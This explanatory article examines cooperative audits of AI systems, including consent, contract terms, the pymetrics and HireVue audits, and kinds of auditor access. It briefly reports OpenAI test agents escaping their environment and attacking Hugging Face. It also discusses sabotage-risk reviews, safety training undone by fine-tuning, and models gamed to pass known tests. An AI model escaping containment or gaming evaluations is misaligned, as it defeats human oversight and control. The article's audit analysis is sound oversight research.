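# Cooperative third-party audits of AI systems: consent and auditor access

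## What is a cooperative audit, and how does it differ from an adversarial one?

A cooperative audit of an AI system is an examination by outsiders that the company behind the system agrees to and helps with. The company may share source code, let the auditors question its engineers, or run unreleased models for them. In an adversarial audit, the auditors work without the company's help, using only what a customer or member of the public can access, and the company often learns of the audit only when the results appear. Both kinds exist because outsiders find it hard to check a company's claims about its own system, for instance that a hiring tool treats men and women alike.

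*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made an early case for giving auditors access to developers' private information. It argued that developers have fair reasons to keep trade secrets and personal data from the public, but that the same reasons can tempt them to evade scrutiny. It proposed giving an auditor "privileged and secured access" to this material so that the auditor could tell others whether the developer's claims are accurate.

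### Audit, evaluation and review

An audit compares a system or an organisation with stated criteria and ends in a reasoned conclusion. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own promises. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists the usual purposes: testing compliance, certifying a product, checking a designer's claims, watching an organisation's internal practices and finding vulnerabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose as assurance, which means giving people who never saw the evidence grounds to rely on the result.

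An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It tests what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers might set a model a hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes. An audit would also have to judge whether that level of skill is acceptable and whether the company guards the model well enough. (Usage varies here too. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of a model or the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used.) Practitioners care about the difference. Many people took METR, a research organisation that tests the most capable general-purpose models, for an auditor, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR "has not intended to claim to have audited anything".

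A review starts from a document the company wrote. When the AI developer Anthropic argued in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, METR (2025) checked the argument. Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, METR asked for further evidence in writing and in conversation, and both sides revised their texts several times. METR agreed that the risk was low, but objected that Anthropic had probably been too confident about how well its tests would reveal misaligned reasoning. A review like this can be thorough, but because the company chooses the claim and makes the first version of the case, a reviewer testing that case may miss a danger the company did not think to discuss.

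### Who counts as a third party

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the convention that other industries follow. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone the customer hires examines them, as when a public body buying facial recognition software has an expert check it for bias. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent examiner does the work. The paper gives the example of Facebook, which in 2018 engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess how the platform's entry into Myanmar affected human rights.

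But Facebook hired the assessor, and writers disagree about what to call an outsider who has a contract with the company being examined. Raji and colleagues also distinguish internal from external oversight, and they count such an outsider as internal. Cen and Alur reserve "third party" for examiners whom the company has not hired. *AI auditing* (2024) classifies an auditor with any contractual tie to the company as internal.

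| Examiner | Raji and colleagues | Cen and Alur | *AI auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of the company | First party; internal oversight | Internal | Internal |
| Outside firm under contract to the company | Third party; internal oversight | External | Internal |
| Journalist with no tie to the company | External oversight, by convention not an audit | Third party | External |

A writer who classifies a contracted firm as "internal" is in effect doubting that its findings deserve more trust than a self-assessment. That doubt may be right, but a definition is a poor way to settle it. It is simpler to define a "third party" as an examiner that is neither the developer nor its customer, and to consider payment and independence separately for each examiner.

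### The cooperative audit and its opposite

The term "cooperative audit" comes from *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, and refers to an audit in which external auditors examine the systems of "willing private companies". The team, from Northeastern University, had spent the summer of 2020 examining pymetrics, a firm whose software recommends job candidates to employers, and found that neither existing label fitted their work. Insider audits are carried out by employees, which they were not. Outsider audits give the auditor no privileged access, and in the classic design the target does not know about the test, but pymetrics had invited the team to read its source code.

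In a cooperative audit, the company knows it is being audited and can prepare, a problem that adversarial audits avoid. Wilson and colleagues tried to reduce this problem somewhat by keeping their tests secret. The company knew little beyond which product they were examining and that they might test it with invented data.

Adversarial auditors avoid this problem but lack this access. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) gives journalists, social scientists and affected groups a method for reverse-engineering a system without its developer's cooperation. The best-known example is the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant in the American courts is to reoffend. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), the journalists compared scores with outcomes and found that the program wrongly marked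 Black defendants as high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. The vendor disputed the charge of bias and kept its formula secret. Some researchers, including Urman et al. (2024), use "auditing" to mean adversarial studies.

The kind of audit someone needs depends largely on the question. Verma and colleagues distinguish narrow audits, which test a system's outputs for different inputs, from broad audits, which examine how an organisation governs the building and release of its systems. Outsiders can do a narrow audit without anyone's approval, but a broad one requires the developer's cooperation. ProPublica could use court records to find out how often the scores were wrong and for whom, but it could hardly have learned from them how the vendor tested the scores before selling them.

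"Adversarial" here means that the audit is done without consent, whatever the auditor's attitude. A cooperative audit can still be critical. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers worked from non-public material that Anthropic had given them, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

### Four things that "cooperative" can mean

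People who call an audit cooperative may have any of these in mind:

- the company agrees to the audit;
- it gives the auditor access that the public lacks;
- it helps decide what the auditor will examine;
- it has a say over what the auditor publishes.

An audit is cooperative when the company agrees to it and gives the auditors access, even if the company has no control over the questions or the report. Suppose a software firm sells hospitals a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Its largest customer will not renew its contract without an outside audit, so the firm signs an agreement with a university team and gives it the code and two years of past rankings. Under the agreement, the team chooses the questions and can publish without showing the firm a draft or getting its approval. The audit is still cooperative if the firm's managers first learn from a newspaper that their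 program puts patients who speak little English too far down the queue.

Few companies would sign that, and real agreements usually give them more influence. Before auditing pymetrics, Wilson and colleagues agreed not to question the firm's choice of fairness standard. They kept the final editorial decision, but the firm could comment on drafts and had 30 days to fix any fault before they discussed it publicly. The company therefore had real influence over the audit's scope but only weak influence over publication.

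For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, but each could remove non-public information about itself. Each could also leave the exercise silently at any time before it approved such information for release.

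A say over publication may be a chance to correct errors, a delay, a right to redact, or a veto, and these differ greatly in how they can affect a finding. A redaction may remove only a trade secret, and the auditor can at least mark the gap. Silent withdrawal from an audit is harder for readers to allow for, because outsiders would not know the audit had existed.

### Degrees of consent

The hospital software firm agreed to an audit because a customer left it little choice. Consent ranges from voluntary to nearly compelled, and most cases fall in between. pymetrics was near the voluntary end because it offered to be audited, although it also had a commercial use for the auditors' report, which it planned to give to its clients.

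Commercial pressure comes from customers, investors and insurers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, and note that some insurers already exclude harms from AI entirely. A developer under this pressure can still refuse an audit if it can bear the lost sales or go without insurance.

Public pressure works faster. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, to analyse the event, but limited the scope to 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general's office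 sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, that same week. The analysis must have been almost finished by then, so the subpoena can hardly have prompted it. But the subpoena shows the kind of scrutiny a company faces after a public failure, and why inviting outsiders in might look like the better course.

In the least voluntary cases, the law requires a company to be audited. As Cen and Alur explain, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for those that fail to comply. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Under both laws the company hires the auditor, so it still has much of the choice over who performs the audit, though it cannot refuse to have one. Regulators can go further.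 *Algorithmic audit*, from the DRCF, a forum of British digital regulators, notes that many regulators already have powers to audit algorithmic systems during an investigation, and that some have used them in cases that led to enforcement. When a company has a duty to assist, the audit still differs from an adversarial one because the company opens its records, but its consent is only nominal.

### What each side wants from it

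An auditor first wants the company's permission. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* describes how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking, has kept researchers from even trying to probe algorithms. Copyright and websites' terms of service add to the risk for people who cannot afford a court case. According to *AI auditing*, auditors with no tie to the company also struggle to get the information they need and may face retaliation once they publish. An agreement can remove much of this danger. It also gives auditors explanations of the system, which outsiders rarely get. The Northeastern team began by spending a day with pymetrics employees, learning how the firm built its models. An auditor who has had that kind of introduction is less likely to mistake a quirk of the test set-up for a fault in the product.

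A company that agrees to an audit wants credibility. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit may help a frontier AI developer find faults before they become expensive incidents, reassure hesitant business customers and public agencies, provide evidence that could help in court, and make the developer stand out when it bids for contracts. The company also wants to keep its secrets, and an audit agreement lets experts read its code without revealing it to competitors. At pymetrics, the secrecy terms covered source code, data and internal manuals, but left the auditors free to publish unfavorable results.

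These aims partly conflict. A favourable report is valuable to the company because the auditor could have written an unfavourable one, but the company decides whether the auditor gets access. Brundage and colleagues observe that frontier AI developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Raji and colleagues point to the consultancy ORCAA's audit of the hiring-software company HireVue, in which HireVue controlled the release of the findings and conflicting accounts of them followed.

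Companies can influence an audit without making demands. In METR's 2026 report, the evaluators acknowledged that their dependence on good relations with the companies had affected the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. They set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases they left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to their main assessment. Any editor might leave out such a claim, but METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, which would again require companies to agree.

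## How did the pymetrics audit work, and what did it establish?

The pymetrics audit is one of the few whose terms outsiders can read. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson posted the contract, the work plan, the budget, the lead auditor's non-compete agreement and a lightly redacted copy of the final report. Anyone can therefore compare what the two sides agreed to with what the auditors did.

### The product and the four-fifths rule

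Employers used pymetrics to decide which applicants to interview. Applicants played twelve online games derived from psychological studies, and the software measured 64 traits from their play. For each job, pymetrics asked the employer's best performers in that job, usually 50 to 100 people, to play the same games, then trained a model to distinguish them from a sample of earlier players. Applicants who played like the successful staff scored well. Typically the top 30 per cent received the label "Highly Recommended" and the next 20 per cent "Recommended".

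If an employer's best-rated staff are mostly white men, such a model may learn to favour people who play like white men. pymetrics promised to release no model that broke the four-fifths rule, a test from guidelines that American federal regulators issued in 1978. The rule compares the rates at which different groups pass a selection step:

impact ratio = lowest group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

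Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 45 of the women get through. The selection rates are 60 per cent and 45 per cent, and the ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. This is below the 0.8 threshold, so the step fails. If 48 women got through, it would just pass. Where there are more than two groups, as with race, the ratio is the lowest rate divided by the highest.

The ratio also depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. A model might pass 50 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another at a lenient cut-off, a ratio of 0.9, but 30 and 21 per cent at a strict one, a ratio of 0.7. pymetrics therefore checked its finished models at both of its usual cut-offs. It did so before any real applicant had played, by running each model on a "bias group" of more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their gender and ethnicity.

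### What the two sides agreed

pymetrics sought the audit. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, write that they "were selected" because they had long experience of auditing large platforms such as Google, Uber and Amazon. According to Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Frida Polli of pymetrics put it more bluntly and said that the company had hired them. The contract between pymetrics and Northeastern University set the work to run from 26 March to 31 July 2020. The pandemic then turned the planned visits into video calls.

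The team hesitated to take the company's money because it would invite doubts about their objectivity. But an unpaid audit would suggest that only people who could afford to work for nothing should do this job, and graduate students did some of the work. They settled on a grant of $104,465 to the university, and pymetrics also supplied the computing power. The report's summary describes the payments as "up-front", which is not quite accurate, because there were three instalments and the last was not due until 30 days after the work was to end. The team received all the money before handing over its findings, but the contract did not guarantee that order, so pymetrics could have received unfavourable findings while still owing a third of the fee.

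To keep the company from preparing for particular tests, the auditors asked only general questions during the opening briefings and later requested technical help and more data without explaining why. But the company could already see in the work plan attached to the contract that the auditors would feed the system artificial training samples, such as one consisting entirely of white men. The plan did not mention the tests of missing data, which were the ones that exposed a weakness.

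Pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft of the report. It could check for patentable inventions and have its proprietary information removed, but it could not edit the text or restrict the results in any other way. If it began fixing problems during that time, the auditors would record this in the report. Pymetrics could share the final report only whole and unedited.

pymetrics used its redaction right on one section of the report, a detailed account of how it trains models. The auditors marked the gap and pointed readers to a less detailed description in their 2021 paper. Some auditors would refuse even these terms. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity, told The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that she had turned down audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before public release.

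### What the auditors received

The lead auditor, Christo Wilson, had to sign pymetrics' *Non-Competition Agreement* before he could see any code. For six months after the project, he could not take a job with a competitor if it would use what he had learned, though he could still consult on algorithmic fairness. The team then received the source code, internal documents on the product and its fairness tests, and eight notebooks, the working files of code and results in which pymetrics' data scientists build models.

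One notebook was a blank template. Six came from recent work for clients. Pymetrics picked five of these at random from the previous six months and included the sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness test. The last notebook came with the complete data behind one client's model, and the auditors spent most of their effort on it. They worked inside a virtual machine that pymetrics had set up to prevent leaks. At the end, they watched one of the company's data scientists train, test and release a model, and saw that the process matched the files they had studied.

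That demonstration was their main check on whether the files were genuine. Wilson and colleagues say they assumed good faith and took the code and data to be representative of the real system. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which compares early audits of hiring software, argues that auditors should generally not make such assumptions and should look for signs of manipulation. pymetrics gave no cause for suspicion, but it drew the "random" sample itself, and a less honest company could have left out its worst models.

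### What the auditors found

The first two questions, and the simplest, were whether the code applied the four-fifths rule as the company's documents described and whether the models used gender or race as an input. The auditors read the code and found that it calculated the ratio correctly for all seven federal categories, two for gender and five for race and ethnicity. The training data contained no demographic information and no obvious proxies for it, such as postcodes. The company used demographic data only afterwards, to test the models for bias.

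The auditors next tried to sabotage the system. They imagined a dishonest client who wanted a biased model certified as fair. Such a client might submit data from a uniform group of employees, or have one employee play the games fifty times and present the results as coming from fifty people. The auditors built training data of this sort, including samples overloaded with white men. Every attack failed because the software either stopped when it could not find a model that met the rule, or produced one that complied despite the skewed data.

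No technical barrier stopped a careless or malicious data scientist from training a model, skipping the bias test and uploading the model for use, and the company's servers did not repeat the test. Instead, pymetrics required the data scientist to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, copying in key figures and explaining in writing any departure from the standard process. A second data scientist then reviewed the checklist, so deliberately releasing a biased model would take two people. The auditors judged that this gave "a reasonable level of assurance". The evidence for this safeguard is weaker than the evidence about the code, because the auditors assessed the design of the procedure but did not try to get a biased model past it.

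The data-handling question took the auditors the most work. When players skipped a game or lost their connection, pymetrics filled the gaps in their results with the median (middle) value among all players. This could affect groups unequally, because Black players had more missing traits than others and the values of many traits differed between groups. Depending on the statistical test, 30 to 47 per cent of traits differed significantly between men and women. A Black applicant was therefore more likely to be scored partly on medians that might not suit them.

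To find out how much this mattered, Wilson and colleagues took the 8,120 players in the bias group who had no gaps, deleted between 10 and 50 per cent of the values at random, and filled them in using seven methods. The median performed worst. They then retested the client's original model on data filled in by the other six methods. It still met the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile, well beyond those pymetrics normally used, so using the median had not changed the verdict for this model.

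The auditors also trained new models on the better data. The fairest one used a decision tree to fill the gaps, guessing each missing value from a player's other results, but it recognised only 68 per cent of the high performers, against 75 per cent for the original model. Filling the gaps with a related method, extra trees, gave a model that was about as fair as the original and recognised 77 per cent. They thought this method might be the best choice, but warned that one client's data was not enough to be sure.

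The 2021 paper, which had four pymetrics employees among its authors, describes this result more gently than the report, which the audit team wrote alone. In the paper, Wilson and colleagues say that they found no alternative model that outperformed the original "in terms of fairness or predictive performance", and they omit the figures for brevity. This is consistent with the report if a better model has to win on both counts, since none clearly did. But someone who read only the paper would not learn that pymetrics' method came last of seven, or that another method produced a fairer model. Wilson and colleagues state that the company's staff did not alter the methods or results, and lack of space may well explain the difference, but some readers will still wonder whether the company's co-authorship influenced the account.

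The team could not directly audit the bias group, on which the reliability of the fairness test depends. The group contained only people who had applied for jobs through pymetrics and chosen to answer a demographic survey. pymetrics said that more than 75 per cent of players answered it, and supplied an internal study of four clients' applicants suggesting that willingness to answer did not vary by demographic group. The auditors found this reassuring but not conclusive. As a further safeguard, pymetrics retested models on real applicants after release and withdrew any that failed, but the audit did not cover that process.

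Overall, the team concluded that pymetrics had passed, for its standard product as it stood in summer 2020. The audit established that the company tested its models as it said it did and that the test was hard to evade, but it established less about how fair the models were. Brookings notes that the auditors published no bias statistics for the finished models. They did plot the ratios for the one client's model they studied closely, but readers cannot tell how near the others came to 0.8. The platform had another audit three years later, under New York City's law on hiring tools, and BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) includes a section measuring disparate impact.

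### What the scope left out

Recommending applicants at random would pass the four-fifths rule, because every group would have about the same selection rate and the ratio of those rates would be close to 1. The auditors did not examine whether the games measure ability, or whether the abilities they are said to measure matter for the job. An employer therefore could not have learned from the audit whether pymetrics chose applicants better than random selection would.

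The auditors chose that omission themselves because, as computer scientists, they did not feel competent to judge psychological tests. They agreed to other omissions with pymetrics. They accepted the four-fifths rule and agreed not to question the categories of race and gender, or the company's choice to test models after training instead of correcting the data beforehand. The audit therefore did not apply other definitions of fairness, such as whether the scores predict performance equally well for each group. It also did not cover age or disability.

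The agreement also excluded combinations of groups, which can hide disparities. Suppose a model passes 50 per cent of white men, white women and Black men, but only 36 per cent of Black women, with equal numbers in each group. Women pass at 43 per cent and men at 50, a ratio of 0.86. The figures for Black and white applicants are the same. The model satisfies the rule on both gender and race, although Black women pass at only 0.72 times the rate of everyone else.

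Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, cite the pymetrics paper as an example of audits confined to "a narrow range of concerns set in advance" by the developer. They argue that checking only whether a tool works as intended assumes that the intention is sound. They trace pymetrics' approach to the old idea, which they link to eugenics, that ability is innate and tests can reveal it. They want audit teams to include psychologists, social scientists and historians. Their account of pymetrics relies on public information, so it gives a reason to test the games but no evidence that the games fail. Wilson's team had seen a confidential presentation of the company's validation studies and urged pymetrics to publish the results.

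Wilson and colleagues defend the audit's scope by noting that regulators had proposed the rule and that hiring has unusually clear legal standards. An audit needs a fixed standard, and they credit much of their success to pymetrics having written down its standards in advance. They report that pymetrics was interested in examining combined groups, but all parties agreed to leave them out because a company that picks a less accurate model to meet a standard the law does not recognise may expose itself to a lawsuit.

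This is a fair reason for pymetrics not to choose its models by that standard, but a weaker one for the auditors not to measure the gap. The bias group recorded both gender and ethnicity, so they could have measured it, although a published figure might have been used in court. The critics are right that a pass on these terms tells job seekers little about whether the games treat them sensibly. The auditors never claimed otherwise, and they listed the exclusions at length, but people who hear only that pymetrics passed may think the audit established more than it did.

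### The HireVue audit

In 2020 HireVue, which sells assessments based on recorded video interviews and games, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its ready-made assessments for early-career and campus recruits. ORCAA reported on the work in *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020). According to Brookings, ORCAA examined only HireVue's documentation of one assessment and concluded from it that the assessment met the legal standard for non-discrimination. The rest of the audit consisted of conversations with staff and outsiders about possible improvements. ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models, so it had to rely on the company's description of its system. The Northeastern team, by contrast, attacked pymetrics' code to see whether the fairness check would hold.

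HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had not limited the auditors' access in any way and that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on a single use. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, said she could not comment. The public therefore has only the company's account of why the audit was so shallow. Wilson's team, by contrast, had kept the right to speak about its work.

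In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The announcement said that ORCAA had studied a single case, which HireVue called representative. Brookings, however, reports that ORCAA's own report described the audit as unrepresentative of HireVue's models, and that the audit had not covered the kinds of models most likely to be biased. Several news outlets accused HireVue of misdescribing the work. Brookings says that HireVue put the report behind a non-disclosure agreement, but HireVue told The Markup that it had made the report public.

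ORCAA's audit had some value because it included interviews with job candidates, which the Northeastern team did not conduct. According to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), Zuloaga concluded from the audit that some groups may be less comfortable than others with being interviewed by software, and that this could have skewed all of HireVue's data. Auditors would have been unlikely to discover this by reading code. HireVue also commissioned a separate audit of the question that the pymetrics team had not examined. HireVue's summary (2020) describes how a specialist, Dr Landers, compared the company's assessments with good practice in organisational psychology.

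Ryan Carrier, who heads the auditor-training organisation ForHumanity, argued in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that without agreed standards, neither company's report counts as an audit. That seems too harsh on the pymetrics work, which tested a specific claim against a published rule and reached a reasoned conclusion. But he was right that agreed standards were missing, and in a July 2025 letter on a hiring product, BABL AI (2025) still referred to the "absence of generally accepted standards" for auditing algorithms.

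### Terms an audit agreement must settle

Without such standards, the contract has to do most of the work. The two cases suggest seven things to settle before an audit begins:

- Scope: which products, claims and groups the auditors will examine, and which exclusions the company asked for. Readers will judge an exclusion differently if they know whose idea it was.
- Access: what the auditors will see, who draws the samples, and how long access lasts. The pymetrics contract required the team to delete the data within 24 hours of the project's end date but gave it 60 days from that date to deliver the report. Had the company disputed a finding in the meantime, the auditors could not have gone back to check.
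- Secrecy of tests: how much the company may learn in advance. A work plan can name the subject of a test without describing the method.
- Confidentiality: what counts as secret, who decides, and for how long. At pymetrics the company identified its own proprietary information, and the duty to protect it ended after three years.
- Payment: the amount, the dates, and what happens if someone pulls out. Either side could end the pymetrics contract with 90 days' notice. In a project this short, that left the company only until early May to stop the work before its planned end, unless the university broke the contract.
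- Right of reply: how long the company has to respond or make repairs, and where its response will appear. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because lawyers fear that an audit will turn up a problem the company cannot fix. Thirty days for repairs would not calm that fear, but it does help a company whose faults are fixable.
- Publication: who may release the report, and whether the company may quote from it selectively. pymetrics could announce at the outset that the audit was taking place, but it had to share the final report whole or not at all. A rule like that would not have stopped HireVue from writing a flattering press release, but reporters could have set the full report beside it.

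## What does an auditor need to see, and what can each kind of access show?

Auditors' access limits what they can conclude, and they need different kinds of access to check different claims. The Northeastern team had read pymetrics' code and could vouch for it, but they could not vouch for the company's bias group because they could not audit it directly. Similarly, an auditor has to question a chatbot to find out whether it gives dangerous advice, and read the company's records to find out whether the company ignored a warning about the chatbot.

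### The model itself

Black-box access lets an auditor choose inputs and read the outputs, as any ChatGPT user can. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least this much access. Developers can build many different models from the same data, training method or network design, so none of these determines how the final model will behave. Tests on the finished model give evidence of its behavior, and auditors can reuse them after the company changes how the model works inside.

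One bad answer can disprove a claim such as "our chatbot never explains how to make a nerve agent", but no number of good answers can prove it. If auditors send 3,000 questions drawn at random from ordinary use and the chatbot handles them all safely, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (a common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials). A service that answers a million questions a day could still fail a thousand times daily, and this limit does not apply to people who are trying to trick it. Cen and Alur suggest planning an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the system obeys the law, and works out beforehand what evidence would overturn it. That calculation also shows when queries alone will not supply enough evidence.

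*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an early and detailed case for giving auditors more than black-box access. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had until then relied mainly on black-box access. The paper argued that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. Auditors also cannot separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers does not help much, because the explanations language models give often do not match how they reached their answers.

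Grey-box access adds some internal information, most often the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who asks 100 times has about a 99% chance of missing it, but one who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely that exact answer was. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gives more precise estimates from fewer samples. An auditor could use the probabilities to check a claim that the model very rarely recommends a particular drug, but they would not show whether a low probability means that the model lacks the knowledge or was trained to withhold it.

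With white-box access, auditors can inspect a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, which are the values it computes while producing an answer. They can use gradients, which measure how a small change would affect the output, to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a few examples, to see whether an ability that safety training seemed to remove comes back. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training.

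Casper and colleagues also give an example of how white-box access might support a reassuring conclusion. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users' politics. If the auditor can only query the model, they have to collect conversations and look for pandering. Access to the activations also lets them check for any detectable trace of whether the user said they were liberal or conservative. If there is none, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to that fact. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect. They also note that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on openly available models and then trying them on the closed ones, so outsiders can sometimes get part of the benefit without the company's help. Even complete access to the weights, however, doesn't show what the developers intended or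 knew.

Cen and Alur accept that last point, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ over how much access auditors should have by default. Cen and Alur think auditors often do not need to see the whole development process, because audits that must be tailored to each system cannot be run at scale. Casper and colleagues fear that a shallow audit does harm by creating unwarranted trust in the system. Black-box tests on good data may well be enough for a hiring tool that produces one score and has to meet one published ratio, but Casper and colleagues have the better argument when the system is a general-purpose model that anyone can ask anything.

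Writers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count most of it as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues list logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, under grey-box access in their glossary, but include them in the black-box access that their lowest grade of audit requires. An audit report should therefore list exactly what the auditors could do.

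### Unreleased versions

If a model refuses every question about pathogens, a test of its biological knowledge will measure only the refusals. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to turn off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. This lets them check whether the model would be dangerous if someone got past its safeguards. But to judge how hard it would be to get past them, evaluators need the product as customers receive it.

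Checkpoints are copies of a model that the developer saved during training. Comparing them can show when an ability appeared, or whether a late round of training changed the model's behaviour. An auditor could use them to check a developer's claim that a worrying behaviour was absent before a certain stage. Finding no problem in an early checkpoint does not show that the released model has none, because the released model has had more training.

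### Data

Auditors with the training data can check what went into a model, such as whether the developer used copyrighted books or removed abusive images. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used public datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content others had overlooked. But for the reason Cen and Alur give, auditors cannot infer the model's behaviour from its data, and a model trained on a balanced dataset can still be biased.

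Deployment data show how people use the system and what happens to them. The rules for New York's hiring law require auditors to calculate selection rates from records of a hiring tool's real use, and allow test data only where there are too few records for a statistically significant result. Those records can support claims about how past applicants fared, but applicants who never stated their race or sex drop out of the calculation because the rules forbid auditors to guess either.

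Auditors need to see the settings of the live product as much as the usage records. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can change a system's risks without touching the model, by connecting a new tool or loosening a filter. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside a program that chains many of its actions together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, compare this with aviation, where auditors have examined how parts work together since the 1960s. They cite a count by Rismani et al. (2025) that found more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and 3 per cent to the full system. In their own review, they found 58 documents on AI audits that went beyond the model, nearly two-thirds of which proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Auditors who want to test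 a whole system therefore have few established methods to use.

### Documents, staff and premises

Around 2017, Facebook began giving emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. According to Cen and Alur, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021. An outsider running test accounts might have noticed that angry posts did well, but only internal records could show that the company had chosen the weighting, what its staff then found, and how long it took to act.

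Risk assessments, incident reports and decision logs can show what a company knew and when. For example, an auditor can check whether managers had seen the safety results before they approved a release. Cen and Alur note that in much of American law, guilt depends partly on intent, which nobody can find by testing a model. The weakness of these documents is that the company wrote them. A log with no incidents may mean that nothing went wrong, or that nobody wrote anything down. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to learn who produced each document and what incentives the writers had, so they can judge how far to trust it.

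Interviewing staff is often the quickest way to learn how a dataset was built and what is missing from it, which the file itself may not reveal. For example, two years of rankings from a hospital program that ranks emergency patients might look complete until an engineer mentions that the system deletes the records of patients who leave before a nurse sees them. If people who speak little English give up waiting more often, the remaining records would underrepresent them. Interviews are also a good way to find out whether staff follow the written procedure when a deadline is close. They are poor evidence of what a model can do, since staff may be wrong about that. Employees also may not speak freely about their employer.

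Auditors on the company's premises can watch a procedure from start to finish and check who can reach the machines that hold the weights. Brundage and colleagues describe a company that guards its public service well and its research systems badly. An auditor who tested only the public service would miss the greater danger, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards. But a visit shows only what happens that day. When the Northeastern team watched a pymetrics data scientist release a model, they learned that the process could work as described, but not that it always did.

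### Time and computing power

Auditors need time to use any of this access. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week or so, evaluators can run tests they already have and report whether they found anything alarming. They usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that broke, so they cannot rule out that a more determined effort would find a problem. A week is also too short to make much use of a thousand pages of records. During a longer audit, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

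Computing power also limits what auditors can show. If the company limits the number of queries they can send, they may not get enough results to tell a real effect from chance. Brundage and colleagues therefore count computing power for repeat runs, and technical help from the company, as part of access.

### Why companies refuse

Companies fear leaks. Charnock and colleagues explain that even output probabilities can let an evaluator work out a model's size and aspects of its design, and that notes on how to defeat a safeguard would help criminals if they leaked. An evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Brundage and colleagues mention that privacy law may also limit access, and that export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Supervising auditors also takes time from staff who may be busy with a release.

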